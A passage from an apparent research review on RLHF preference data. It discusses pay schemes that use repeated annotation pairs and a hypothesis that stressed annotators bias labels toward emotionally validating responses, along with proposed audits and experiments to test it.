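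Paying in proportion to the number of matches would reduce the penalty. Liu and colleagues also prove that it works better for the company as the number of repeats grows. When the repeats quadruple, the company's loss from being unable to observe care directly falls to about a quarter of its previous size, compared with slightly under half for an all-or-nothing bonus. But annotators assigned closer pairs would still earn less for the same effort.

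A fairer scheme would tie pay to annotators' answers on obvious pairs and use ordinary repeats only for research. The eight-week study should pay a flat fee so that annotators have no motive to memorise their answers.

### Changes caused by an annotator's stress

Some preference changes may affect many annotators at once. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators under prolonged stress, such as from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. A language model trained on their labels might then validate distressed users' feelings and be slow to suggest practical help.

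More labels would not remove such a bias. If stress raises the probability of choosing the supportive response by 15 percentage points, and 20 percent of labels come from stressed annotators, the average probability rises by 3 points. On an evenly balanced pair, that adds 0.12 to the supportive response's score relative to the other. Shared working conditions would also make the bias harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

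They propose an audit that looks for signs of this bias in what models write. It would use 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and ambiguous safety questions, and collect at least five responses per model to each prompt. Software would measure, among other things, how early a response validates the user's feelings and how often it validates them compared with how often it gives advice. They predict that the supportive pattern will be strongest on distressing prompts and weak on neutral ones.

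Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a pilot study but report no results, and the pilot would only check whether their measurements work. It would compare three training stages of the Tulu 3 model family, for which GPT-4o, another language model, supplied preference ratings. They acknowledge that a positive result therefore couldn't show that human stress was responsible. The most direct test would be whether annotators' preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, but only annotation companies hold the records needed to check this.

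*It's Up to Interpretation* tested a related idea with language models instead of human annotators. The models' preferences varied with the emotional state they were given, and standard measures of between-annotator agreement couldn't distinguish this variation from random noise. But a model given an emotional state may be reproducing what people have written about that emotion, so the result is weak evidence about how tired or distressed annotators choose.

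Researchers could test the hypothesis on people by using repeated pairs. Annotators would compare a validating response with a practical one, work through either distressing or neutral material, and then judge the same pair again. Random flips would go in both directions equally often, whereas stress should produce more flips towards the validating response. Detecting a 15-point shift with 80 percent probability would require about 170 independent repeats in each group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that experiments which induce stress need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants. Companies could avoid causing extra distress by adding a few repeated pairs before and after the sensitive work their annotators already do.
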